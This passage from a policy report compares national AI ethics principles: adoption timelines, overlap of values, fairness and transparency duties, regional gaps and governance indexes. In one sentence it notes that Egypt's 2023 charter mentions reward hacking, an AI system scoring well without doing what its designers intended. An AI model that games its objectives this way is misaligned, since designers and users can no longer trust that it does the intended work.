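| 2023 | Serbia (23 March), United Kingdom (29 March, broad only), Egypt (19 April), Saudi Arabia (September) | Peru (July), Canada (September), Indonesia (December), Israel (December) | 3 | 4 | 8 |
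| 2024 | – | Vietnam (June), Malaysia (September), Costa Rica (October), Uruguay | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | India (5 November, broad only) | New Zealand (July), Kazakhstan (November), Taiwan (December) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2026 | Mauritius (9 April) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 11 | 14 | 33 |

China was second among the confirmed countries. Third place is uncertain because Malta's revised text has no exact date and could have appeared before or after Australia's. India's date would move from 2025 to 2021 if its earlier "approach document" counted as an adopted set of principles.

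The confirmed entries peak in 2019 and 2023, and there are none from 2021 or 2024. But nine provisional entries date from those two years, so the gaps may reflect which texts have been checked more than what governments were doing.

The next table uses the broad count to show each region's first country and the median year of its entries. Where the table lists two years, the median falls between them.

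| Region | First confirmed country | Median year, confirmed | Median year including provisional |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, South and South-East Asia | Japan, 2019 | 2019–20 | 2022 |
| Europe | Malta, 2019 | 2023 | 2020 |
| Oceania | Australia, 2019 | 2019 | 2022 |
| Americas | United States, 2020 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Jordan, 2022 | 2022 | 2022–23 |
| Africa | Egypt, 2023 | 2024–25 | 2024–25 |

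The starting years are more reliable than the medians. Confirming every provisional entry would change only one of them, with Türkiye moving the Middle East and Central Asia from 2022 to 2021. The medians are based on as few as one country. Europe's median would fall by three years if Denmark and Norway were counted, and it is 2021 under the strict count, which excludes the United Kingdom.

### Did international texts and ChatGPT set off waves?

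If an international text prompted governments to write their own principles, more countries should have published in the year after it than in the year before. The same test works for generative AI, which began to spread rapidly with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The table uses the broad count and compares the 12 months up to the end of the month of each event with the 12 months that followed.

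| Event | Confirmed, year before | Confirmed, year after | Including provisional, year before | Including provisional, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, May 2019 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

With numbers this small, some increases will be due to chance. The 14 confirmed countries published at an average rate of about 1.8 a year from January 2019 to early December 2026. If they had acted independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution would give the probability of exactly k new countries in a year:

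P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the average number of countries publishing per year. With λ = 1.8, three or more countries would publish in about a quarter of all years, so the increase after the OECD text is unremarkable. Five or more would publish in about 4% of years, which makes the increase after ChatGPT harder to attribute to chance. Including the provisional entries weakens that result, because the probability of seven or more countries publishing in a year would then be about 13%.

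#### Who had already started writing?

Drafting dates are a better test, because governments need time to write and consult. Australia took seven months from its discussion paper to its final principles, and South Korea took eight months from forming a research group to adopting its 2020 standards.

Of the five countries confirmed to have published principles in the year after ChatGPT came out, at least three had started work on them before the release. The United Kingdom published its proposal in July 2022 and Saudi Arabia published its draft that August. The United Arab Emirates published its principles within about a month of the release, too soon to have started work after it. Canada's provisional entry is the clearest response to generative AI, because it is a code for that technology.

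The OECD's influence is also hard to infer from the publication dates. China published its principles 26 days after the OECD did, so its committee must already have been at work. Malta took its four principles from the EU's guidelines. The best evidence of OECD influence comes from Australia, which added its three OECD-like headings only after the OECD text appeared.

Countries also influenced the OECD. Japan had been promoting international AI principles since 2016, and South Korea chaired the group of more than 50 experts that drafted the OECD's principles. Park and colleagues write that South Korea's 2020 standards largely followed guidance from elsewhere. Because a country can help write an international text and later publish a similar national one, similarity alone does not show who influenced whom.

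The EU's expert group was another source besides the OECD. The Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* cites the group's draft guidelines in its discussion of how to define AI. Japan's document came out before either the OECD or the EU group had published its final text.

The number of countries issuing their first principles fell from six to one after UNESCO's Recommendation, counting provisional entries. This rules out a large immediate effect but not a slower one. Serbia and Egypt both drew on UNESCO's text when they adopted their principles 16 and 17 months after the Recommendation, although the timing alone would suggest they were responding to ChatGPT.

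A comparison with unaffected countries would be stronger evidence, but there are hardly any. Nearly every country belongs to UNESCO, and some countries that did not formally adhere to the OECD's principles accepted them in another way. China, for example, endorsed the five principles through the G20 in 2019, as Bryson points out.

### How national AI strategies spread

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that emerging economies adopted more than half of the new national AI strategies in 2024. High-income countries were adding strategies more slowly and mostly consolidating earlier ones.

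The timeline of principles shows a similar shift from high-income to emerging economies. Six countries published principles in 2019, including provisional entries, and all but China were high-income economies. All four countries in 2024 were emerging economies, but none of those four entries is confirmed, so this is weaker evidence than Stanford's finding about strategies.

The recent spread of national AI strategies does not necessarily mean that principles have spread too. Stanford HAI names seven countries as examples: Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. Of these, only Costa Rica is in the timeline, and its entry is provisional. If the strategies of Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria turned out to contain named norms, the broad count would grow mainly in its later years and the 2023 peak would stand out less.

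The Stanford data come largely from the consultancy Oxford Insights and record what governments have published, not what they have carried out. The earliest year on the map of strategies is 2019, although Canada had a strategy in 2017 and Mauritius in 2018. The chapter gives no yearly totals, so readers cannot tell how many countries "more than half" represents.

Stanford HAI attributes the spread partly to international cooperation, technical assistance and policy diffusion, in which governments adopt one another's ideas. Mauritius, the most recent country in the timeline, fits this explanation because the United Nations Development Programme supported its work on the 2026 guidelines. That support is more direct evidence of outside influence than a publication date.

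## Do the sets contain the same principles?

National sets of AI principles mostly cover the same subjects, but they often use the same words for different duties. How similar two sets look also depends on whether a survey compares only their headings or their full text.

The usual starting point is Jobin and colleagues' 2019 survey of 84 documents. They assigned passages from the documents to categories and ended up with eleven values.

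| Value | Documents (of 84) | Share | Other terms that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Explainability, disclosure and others |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Inclusion, non-discrimination, redress, challenge and others |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% | Safety, security, prevention and others |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
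| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% | Well-being, peace, common good and others |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | Consent, choice, empowerment and others |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | None |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | Environment, energy, resources |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | None |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | Social security, cohesion |

No value appears in all 84 documents, and five appear in more than half. The ranking partly reflects how many terms count toward each value. Sixteen terms count toward justice and fairness, but only one counts toward dignity. However, privacy has two terms and still ranks above beneficence, which has six.

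The figures cover issuers of every kind as of 2019, so national sets need their own comparison.

### One set from each region

The next table compares the headings of six sets with the eleven values. Five are confirmed free-standing sets. The sixth, Brazil's, is still provisional, but it is included because the Americas have no confirmed free-standing set. For Egypt, the table uses the 2023 charter, not the March 2026 guidelines.

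A set gets a "yes" only if one of its headings contains a term from the 2019 survey's list.

| Value | South Korea 2026 | Saudi Arabia 2023 | Malta 2019 | Brazil 2021 | Egypt 2023 | Australia 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Justice and fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-maleficence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
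| Privacy | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Beneficence | Upper level | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Freedom and autonomy | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Trust | Doubtful | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sustainability | Upper level | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Dignity | Upper level | Doubtful | – | – | – | – |
| Solidarity | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Total "yes" | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Several of these codings are open to dispute:

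- Counting South Korea's three upper-level values would raise its total from five to eight.
- The Korean heading *silloeseong* contains the word for trust, but the government translates it as "reliability". A Korean-speaking coder could therefore record trust where an English-speaking one would not.
- Brazil's "sustainable development" may refer mainly to the economy. It counts because the OECD principle from which Brazil took the phrase also covers protecting natural environments.
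- Saudi Arabia's "humanity" might include dignity, but the word itself is not on the list.
- Malta's text deals with accountability under fairness, so the missing "yes" for responsibility comes from its choice of headings.

The comparison also depends on which European country is used as the example. The British principles, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission lists them, have a heading for accountability but none for autonomy. If Britain replaced Malta, responsibility would appear in all six sets and autonomy in none.

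Australia and Britain both have a separate heading for contestability. The table has no such category because the 2019 scheme includes challenge and redress under justice. A country that gave its citizens a strong right of appeal would therefore score no higher than one that only promised to avoid bias.

"Human-centred" headings fit the scheme even less well. South Korea, Brazil, Egypt and Australia all have one, but the list of eleven values does not include it. The texts under the heading also differ. South Korea's is mostly about people's own judgement and control over AI, and Australia's covers human rights, diversity and autonomy. Egypt's National Council for AI used the heading for citizens' well-being, job protection, military AI and support for start-ups. A coder would have to assign the same heading to autonomy in one country and to beneficence in another.

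### What changes when the full text counts?

The full texts of the South Korean, Australian and Egyptian sets are much more alike than their headings are. The four most common values appear in the headings of all three, so the table covers only the other seven values.

| Value | South Korea | Australia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Own heading | Own heading | Consent and anonymisation, under security and safety |
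| Beneficence | The common good | Own heading | Citizens' well-being, under human-centredness |
| Freedom and autonomy | Judgement and choice; control over personal data | Individual autonomy, under human-centred values | Consent to the use of data |
| Trust | Social trust, under the common good | Public trust, under contestability | – |
| Sustainability | Upper-level value | Environmental wellbeing | Protecting the environment |
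| Dignity | Upper-level value | – | – |
| Solidarity | – | – | Doubtful: support for displaced workers |
| Total, with the four common values | 10 | 9 | 8 or 9 |

Egypt's total rises from four to eight or nine, and Australia's from seven to nine. Egypt's set looked narrower mainly because its council used five broad labels, while Australia's government wrote eight longer headings.

Solidarity is the hardest value to code. In the 2019 survey, it mostly concerned AI's effects on work and included calls for a strong safety net. Egypt's guideline on retraining and supporting workers who lose their jobs to AI fits that description but contains none of the listed words. South Korea dropped its solidarity heading in 2026, but the new text still calls for AI's benefits to be spread across countries, regions and social groups. That would count as justice under the 2019 scheme, because justice there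 includes distribution.

Full-text coding has its own bias towards longer documents, which have more chances to mention each value. South Korea's text and annex run to more than 20 pages, while Egypt's charter has five. A passing mention also counts as much as a detailed rule. Australia gets credit for trust because one sentence under contestability says the possibility of redress is important for public trust.

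Comparing headings shows which subjects the drafters wanted readers to notice, but only the full text shows every subject they covered. Neither comparison measures how strict the rules are.

### Do the OECD principles omit privacy?

Tidjon and Khomh concluded in 2022 that the OECD principles leave out privacy. The wording shows how reading only the headings produces that result.

| | 2019 version | 2024 version |
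|---|---|---|
| Heading of principle 1.2 | "Human-centred values and fairness" | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, "including fairness and privacy" |
| Text of principle 1.2 | Lists "privacy and data protection" among the values to respect | Lists the same phrase |

The 2019 OECD text also mentions privacy elsewhere. Its safety principle says that organisations should manage privacy risks at each stage of a system's life, and the text also recommends that governments support open datasets that respect privacy. The claim that privacy was missing was therefore wrong even before the revision.

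In 2024 the OECD expanded some headings "for clarity", adding privacy to the heading of principle 1.2. A survey of headings would record privacy as a new principle that year, although the phrase about privacy in the text beneath had not changed. *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's website, describes the revision as having an "enhanced focus" on privacy, among other subjects. This description fits the new heading better than the basic commitment to privacy, which was already in the text.

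The OECD principles contain little detail on privacy, partly because the OECD wrote them to complement its existing privacy guidelines. They do not explain, for example, when a company may reuse customer data to train a model. South Korea's principles go further, stating that organisations should process personal data only as far as a specified purpose requires and should help people exercise their right to have data corrected or deleted.

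The mistake also affects countries that borrowed the list. Brazil's headings follow the 2019 version, so Brazil has no "yes" for privacy in the table of headings.

### What does "fairness" require?

All six sets have fairness in a heading. In the three full texts, it leads to quite different duties.

| | South Korea | Australia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Prevent unjust discrimination; give everyone access to AI; let those affected take part in the debate | Avoid unfair discrimination; make systems accessible; consult people who may be affected | Avoid harm; let people challenge results; test with a representative group; watch for changes in the data |
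| Groups named | Groups defined by sex, age, disability, race or social status | Groups defined by age, disability, race, sex, intersex status, gender identity or sexual orientation | Children, disabled people, and people with less money or education |
| Limits or additions | Equal access does not mean equal results | Decisions should comply with anti-discrimination law | Foreign products must respect religious and social traditions |

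Suppose a foreign company sells a system that ranks job applicants in South Korea, Australia and Egypt. In South Korea, the company should look for bias in the data and the results, though the *Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles* acknowledge that developers can hardly remove all bias. In Australia, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources also expects developers to consider unequal effects on gay and transgender applicants. In Egypt, the company would have to train the system on local data and follow local customs. If those customs disadvantaged a group that the Australian text protects, the system could be fair under one text and unfair under the other.

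The texts also place the right to challenge a decision under different principles. In 2019 the OECD put it under transparency, together with a right to clear information about the factors behind the decision. Egypt's council copied the OECD's wording almost exactly but put it under fairness. South Korea also mentions the right under transparency, while Australia gave it a separate heading. A survey that counted transparency duties would therefore include this right for the OECD and South Korea but miss it for Egypt, even though the Egyptian text contains the same right.

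The principles on transparency vary less, but they still place the duty on different people. Under Egypt's principles, people have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, while under Australia's they should be able to find out. South Korea's annex extends the duty to users, who should disclose that they used AI when sharing its output if the context calls for it. Under the same annex, developers who train AI on copyrighted works should disclose where the material came from and how they used it.

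A program that counts terms can miss differences in meaning, even when a word seems precise. In 57 government documents, Saheb found "autonomy" used for both the independence of a disabled person who relies on AI and the independence of AI systems themselves. Most governments want more of the first and less of the second. To avoid confusing such meanings, Saheb examined important words together with the sentences around them.

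### Are there regional differences?

Some differences do follow local concerns, but fewer than one might expect from the headings.

Economic development is a good example. Brazil's first heading begins with "inclusive growth", a phrase taken from the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a priority of the Global South. Egypt's charter is more distinctive because it names hunger, illiteracy and corruption among the problems that government AI should help reduce, and gives priority to systems that support start-ups and small businesses.

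Egypt also comes closest to a principle of national sovereignty. Its rules for foreign products cover local data and traditions, which gives the country some say over technology that others build. None of the other full texts compared here has a similar rule. South Korea expects countries with more AI capacity to accept more responsibility, but this is an appeal to other governments, not a condition for selling products.

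China's first principle, harmony and friendliness, has no counterpart in the six lists of headings. This is evidence that the language differs, but the heading alone does not show that Chinese developers have different duties. Indigenous authority over data is an even narrower case, because neither count includes the New Zealand texts that address it.

Some apparent regional differences may reflect when the texts were written. South Korea's text mentions chatbots that harm people's mental health and AI-generated sexual images made without consent. Australia's mentions neither, but its government wrote it seven years earlier, before generative AI was in wide use. Egypt's 2023 charter already mentions reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted.

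### Is there a real consensus?

The case for convergence is stronger than it was in 2019. Transparency, fairness and the avoidance of harm appear in the headings of all six sets, and responsibility appears in five. The three full texts share eight of the eleven values. Sustainability, which only 17% of the earlier documents mentioned, appears in the headings of three sets, or four if South Korea's upper level is counted. Six hand-picked sets are too few to measure a trend, but governments no longer seem to ignore sustainability.

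The three full texts also agree on some fairly specific duties:

- People should know, or be able to find out, when they are dealing with AI.
- Humans should be able to intervene in what a system does.
- It should be clear who is responsible for a system.
- People whom a system harms should have a way to challenge the result.

The texts agree that people and organisations, rather than AI, should be held responsible. Egypt's charter rules out legal personality for AI, South Korea tells users not to shift responsibility to it, and Australia says identifiable people and organisations should answer for outcomes. In 2019, Jobin and colleagues found that the documents they reviewed disagreed about whether AI itself should be accountable in the way a person is.

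Governments did not reach the same principles independently. Brazil and Egypt borrowed from the OECD, and Malta from the EU's expert group. The British and Israeli principles also reflect the OECD's, according to an OECD assessment in a document from the Austrian Federal Chancellery. The similarity of the six lists is therefore weaker evidence of a shared morality than it would be if they had been written independently. Copying is still a form of agreement, because a government that adopts a borrowed rule has accepted it.

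A more serious objection is that it is easy to agree on a list of principles when nobody has to choose between them. In an example from Jobin and colleagues, developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people may want more control over their own information. Both demands appear in a single Egyptian guideline, under which data should make minorities visible and developers need written consent before using anyone's personal data. If many members of a minority refused, the guideline would not settle which aim comes first.

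Governments that do address such conflicts give different answers. A hospital, for example, might have to choose between a very accurate model that nobody can explain and a simpler, slightly less accurate one. Egypt's charter favours the simpler model in cases of doubt, if it is accurate enough. South Korea leaves the balance to the people involved. Australia has no rule for this choice, but it allows interference with some human rights where that is reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

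The popularity of transparency may reflect the same problem. Jobin and colleagues mention an argument that transparency is less an ethical principle than a condition that can help or hinder other principles. A bank can explain why it rejected a loan application, and people may still disagree about whether the rejection was fair. Governments can therefore all support transparency without agreeing on what makes a decision good.

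Governments largely agree on which subjects matter and on several procedures, such as disclosure and appeal. There is much less evidence that they agree on what counts as a fair result or on which principle should take priority when principles conflict.

Some of that disagreement is deliberate. Egypt's council called most international recommendations "quite generic" and thought each country should interpret them locally. Jobin and colleagues also wanted governments to coordinate their principles without erasing cultural and moral differences. A company that works in several countries may be able to plan with one list of topics, but it still has to check in each country which groups to protect and how far to adapt its product to local norms.

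## How large is the gap between regions, and what explains it?

In Asia, 13% of countries have a confirmed free-standing set of AI principles, the highest share of any region, while no country in the Americas has one. Richer countries are more likely to have published a set, but wealth cannot explain why so few EU members have done so. Most EU members appear to have relied on EU texts instead.

### Coverage by continent

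The percentages in the table are shares of each continent's United Nations members. Europe includes Russia and Cyprus, and Asia includes Türkiye and the Caucasus. Taiwan is left out because it is not a UN member. The last column gives the share of people living in countries included in the broad count, based on rounded 2024 populations.

| Continent | UN members | Strict count | Broad count | Broad count with provisional entries | People covered, broad count |
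|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 46 | 6 (13%) | 7 (15%) | 15 (33%) | 64% |
| Oceania | 14 | 1 (7%) | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) | 59% |
| Europe | 44 | 2 (5%) | 3 (7%) | 5 (11%) | 10% |
| North America | 23 | 0 | 1 (4%) | 3 (13%) | 56% |
| Africa | 54 | 2 (4%) | 2 (4%) | 2 (4%) | 8% |
| South America | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 (42%) | 0% |
| World | 193 | 11 (6%) | 14 (7%) | 32 (17%) | 45% |

The confirmed rates are minimums, and the ranking could change a lot. South America would move from last place to first if its five provisional entries were confirmed. Africa would rise from 4% to 24% if all 11 of its unchecked strategies and policies contained norms. Each country also counts for more in continents with few countries, so one more set of principles would add seven percentage points to Oceania's rate but less than two to Africa's.

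North America ranks first by number of documents, as in the survey by Corrêa and colleagues, but that ranking mostly reflects where companies and other organisations tend to write guidelines.

The broad count includes only 7% of countries, but 45% of the world's people live in them. The share is 64% in Asia, where India accounts for almost half of it, and 56% in North America, where the United States accounts for all of it. Both countries are in the broad count only, so these high shares depend on counting principles that appear inside a policy document.

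The gap between developed and developing economies is easier to interpret. Of the 51 UN members in the Global North, seven (14%) are in the broad count, compared with seven of the 142 (5%) in the Global South. Including provisional entries would raise these shares to 24% and 14%. The Global North is ahead either way, but its share would go from almost three times the Global South's to less than twice.

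### How the Global Index on Responsible AI works

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of government action. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa released this second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria. It includes 135 countries and territories, down from 138 in the first edition (IDRC, *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*).

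More than 160 people worked on the data. Researchers in each country looked for public evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, including texts in the national languages, which avoids the language gap in the early surveys. Three more layers of reviewers then checked their answers. The team assessed 376 laws, policies and other texts, and 828 government initiatives.

The team chose countries where it could find suitable researchers, and governments could not decide whether to be included. Malta, Denmark, Türkiye, Russia and all the Pacific island states are missing, and these gaps matter when comparing principles.

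The scoring favours binding law over voluntary principles. For each of 17 policy topics, such as fairness or labour protection, a researcher records up to two texts and up to three government initiatives for each text. A text can score up to 16 points, and initiatives can contribute at most 6 more. Adams and colleagues give the strongest kind of binding law 12 points for its legal form, a guideline 7 points and a draft 1 point. The remaining points are for matters such as scope and public consultation, but guidelines are not eligible for all of them, so a voluntary set of principles classed as a guideline can score at most 9 of the 16 points, however good its content.

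The policy topics make up 60% of the final score, and civil society's involvement in AI governance makes up 10%. The other 30% comes from general conditions such as the rule of law and the price of mobile devices. Kosovo gets zero for AI policy but still scores 19 out of 100 because of these other components.

As a result, a country's score is a poor indicator of whether it has a set of principles. Norway, Italy and Ireland have the three highest scores, but none has a confirmed free-standing set. Among the countries in the strict count, Australia ranks highest, at 23rd. Saudi Arabia is 67th and Mauritius 84th, although Mauritius launched its guidelines after the period the data covers.

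### What the index found

The average score is about 35 out of 100, with 55 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South. The regional figures below show the average number of topics, out of 17, that a country's adopted texts cover. These texts include strategies and laws as well as lists of principles.

| Region in the index | Countries | Topics covered | Topics covered by binding texts | Average score |
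|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 2 | 82% | 56% | 54 |
| Europe | 32 | 71% | 46% | 54 |
| Middle East | 10 | 49% | 3% | 32 |
| South and Central America | 14 | 44% | 15% | 39 |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 41% | 8% | 33 |
| Africa | 39 | 21% | 5% | 22 |
| Caribbean | 8 | 13% | 2% | 22 |

Adams and colleagues found a national AI policy or an equivalent text in 73 countries, compared with 32 UN members in the broad count, including provisional entries. One reason for the difference is that their index counts a policy on skills and infrastructure even if it states no principles.

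Between the two editions, the gap between the Global North and the Global South narrowed in relative terms but widened in absolute terms. The average number of topics covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. The North covered 3.3 times as many topics as the South in the first edition and 2.4 times as many in the second, but the difference grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. These figures include only the 130 countries in both editions and only evidence that the team could classify in the same way. The overall scores are not comparable between editions because the method changed.

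Most of the new texts in the Global South are soft law. Non-binding texts account for 78% of cases in the Global South and 42% in the Global North. A case is one topic covered in one country. Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide, with 66% in the North and 45% in the South.

The report gives the number of governments that have shown some commitment to responsible AI as 126 in a foreword by Vilas Dhar and 128 in the main text. The country table supports the higher figure, because seven countries or territories have an AI policy score of zero: Afghanistan, Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kosovo, Liberia, South Sudan and Tunisia.

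### How much of Europe's lead comes from EU law?

Adams and colleagues count three EU laws as binding national texts for each member state: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. Together they cover ten of the 17 topics, including children's rights, transparency and labour protection. A member state whose own government had written nothing about AI would therefore still have more than half the topics covered.

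The published figures allow a rough estimate of EU law's effect. Europe's 32 countries and 17 topics make 544 country-topic pairs, of which adopted texts cover 388, or 71%. EU law could account for up to 200 of these, since it covers ten topics and the country table includes 20 EU members (the text says 21). If none of the 20 had a national text on any of those ten topics, Europe's coverage without EU law would be 35%, lower than in the Middle East, Latin America, and Asia and Oceania.

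The real figure must be between 35% and 71%, because some members also have national texts on the same topics. Binding coverage in Europe could fall further, from 46% to as little as 9%.

EU law also explains much of the recent change. The index records 76 cases in which a country gained binding coverage between editions. Countries in the Global North account for 67 of them, 51 of which come from EU law. Without those 51, the North had 16 gains and the South had nine.

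Crediting EU law to member states makes sense for measuring whether people have legal protection, since a Greek job applicant can rely on EU data protection law. Crediting it makes less sense for judging what the Greek government has decided for itself. It also overstates current protection, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

A count of national AI ethics principles should separate countries' own principles from those of the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. It lists the domestic rules of France and Germany separately from EU law. Germany's own rules, for example, do not cover the assessment of systemic risks, although EU law does.

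### Income and the AI industry

Of the 14 countries in the broad count, eight are high-income and none is low-income. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, found a similar pattern among 40 countries. High-income countries averaged 58 out of 100 for their governance instruments, such as strategies and laws, compared with 38 for middle-income countries.

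Income helps because writing, consulting on and enforcing a policy takes skilled staff. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) argues in another foreword to the index that weak implementation in developing countries often reflects a lack of money, infrastructure and technical expertise, not a lack of ambition. But some poorer countries are ahead of richer ones. Nigeria scores 51 for AI policy in the index and the Kyrgyz Republic scores 55, compared with 49 for Japan and 46 for Canada. Jordan and Egypt also published free-standing sets of principles, while most Western European countries did not.

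A large AI industry is a weaker explanation. It fits the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, where governments had both companies to regulate and experts to consult, but not Malta, Serbia, Jordan or Mauritius. Zeng and colleagues also identify countries, such as Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, whose AI development is ahead of their governance. Industry probably explains the number of documents better than the number of national sets of principles, since companies write many of the documents.

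A country's rank also depends heavily on what an index measures. Among the 14 countries in both editions of the AGILE Index, China came first and the United States second, but in the Global Index they are 42nd and 27th. The AGILE Index, produced by Zeng's team in Beijing, treats AI development as one of four pillars. The Global Index, by Adams and colleagues, focuses on human rights and deducts points when governments use AI in unacceptable ways, such as for mass biometric surveillance.

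### Does the language of the search explain the gap?

Language barriers probably lower the counts for Africa, the Arab world and Latin America, where many official texts have not been checked. But the gap remained when the index's researchers searched in local languages, with adopted texts covering only 21% of topics in Africa.

The Caribbean has the lowest coverage of any region, even though six of the eight countries that the index places there have English as an official language, so an English search should find their documents. The Spanish-speaking Dominican Republic has by far the highest score in the group. Small populations and small civil services are a more likely reason for the low figures than language. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) puts Caribbean nations and Pacific island states in the same category, and links differences within the Global South to unequal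 access to infrastructure, capital and AI models.

### OECD members and the EU exception

Five of the 38 OECD members (13%) are in the broad count, compared with nine of the 155 other UN members (6%). The gap is wider with provisional entries included, at 37% and 12%. Income probably explains some of it, since most OECD members are wealthy.

Separating EU members from the others reveals a much larger difference:

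| OECD members | Countries | Broad count | With provisional entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | 22 | 0 | 1 (5%) |
| Outside the EU | 16 | 5 (31%) | 13 (81%) |

Among OECD countries outside the EU, only Iceland, Mexico and Switzerland have no confirmed or provisional entry, while Denmark is the only EU member with even a provisional one. Countries in both groups are mostly rich and all have endorsed the OECD principles, so neither income nor OECD membership can easily explain the contrast. The EU's shared guidelines and the expected AI Act are a better explanation. Part of the contrast may still disappear, since nobody has checked every EU member's AI strategy for ethical norms.

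A preference for law over principles best explains Europe's low count, if EU law is included. It explains less elsewhere. Japan, South Korea and Italy all passed national AI laws in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, but Japan and South Korea also have principles. Peru and Kazakhstan include their principles in their laws. The Middle East is the reverse of Europe, with three free-standing sets of principles but binding texts on only 3% of topics.

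### Why is so much of the Global South's guidance non-binding?

Dhar thinks weak bargaining power explains more of the gap between regions than limited capacity, the usual explanation. A government may hesitate to impose strict duties on foreign companies if its hospitals and banks depend on their systems and have no alternative. Peru has binding rules, which shows that drafting them is not the obstacle.

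Okolo and Raji say that frameworks such as the OECD principles have spread even though most countries of the "Global Majority" did not help write them. According to Schwab and colleagues, 11 states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its AI treaty, including five from Latin America but none from Africa.

These arguments explain weak enforcement better than they explain missing principles. A voluntary list is easy to publish and gives foreign companies no reason to leave. If weak bargaining power were the main problem, developing countries should have many voluntary sets of principles and few laws. That pattern fits the Middle East, but not what has been confirmed so far in Africa.

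### Outside help and UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO offers governments a Readiness Assessment Methodology to help them apply its 2021 Recommendation. A national team and an independent expert answer questions about the country's laws, society, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure. The resulting country report recommends next steps for the government.

An assessment is a diagnosis, so completing one does not give a country its own principles. The effect of assessments is also hard to measure, because governments that agree to one are probably already interested in AI policy. Chile, for example, published its principles in 2021, before UNESCO offered the assessments, so its assessment cannot explain why it has them, though the report may have influenced the 2024 update.

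UNDP's support for Mauritius is a clearer case of outside help. Opp says UNDP has done AI-related work in more than 50 countries, including help with strategies. Far fewer developing countries have a confirmed set of principles. Outside help can let a willing government publish sooner, but there is little evidence that it is enough on its own.

### When is a missing entry a real absence?

A country without an entry may have no principles, or it may have some that nobody has found. The two cases look the same in a table, so Schwab and colleagues used separate labels for "confirmed absence" and "coverage uncertain".

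The study team recorded an absence only after a researcher had searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of the relevant ministries and regulators, and an outside expert had reviewed the results without naming another text. If the team could not finish the search, the entry stayed uncertain. South Africa was the only one of the 20 jurisdictions with nothing in any of the four areas studied. The study covered general-purpose AI, not ethics principles, but this result is consistent with the withdrawal of South Africa's draft policy.

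Even in a careful index, a score of zero for AI policy may not mean that a country has no draft policy. Tunisia scores zero in the Global Index, which has data up to September 2025, but Okolo and Raji list it among the African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy in July of that year. Both could be right, because the index gives points to a draft only if there is public evidence that the government was still working on it.

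The index can still narrow the search, because it identifies 31 countries with no adopted text on any of the 17 topics, which include fairness, transparency and human oversight. Probably none of them had a national set of principles in September 2025. The country data are free to download, so a researcher could mark these 31 as probable absences and concentrate on the rest. However, public evidence understates the activity of ministries that publish little online, and the error will be largest where official websites are poor.

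### Does counting principles reward paper?

The main objection to counting principles is that a government can improve its position just by publishing a document. Dhar warns that when nearly every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to turn it into protection may fade. The index supports this concern. Transparency is the most widely covered topic, at 58% of countries, but researchers found no sign of implementation in 60% of those countries. Only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use.

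Looking at implementation only partly solves the problem. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops to implement their texts, while only 28 had an independent oversight body. The index awards points for the number of initiatives, so a workshop counts as much as an oversight body. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they do not assess whether any of these initiatives work.

A count of principles shows only which governments have publicly committed themselves, and to what. It is misleading only if someone treats it as a ranking of how well countries protect people. A published commitment also gives critics something specific to hold a government to. Because Egypt's charter was public, for example, the Egyptian rights group AFTE could compare the government's promises with its actions. In a country with no published principles, critics would first have to persuade the government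 that it owed people anything.
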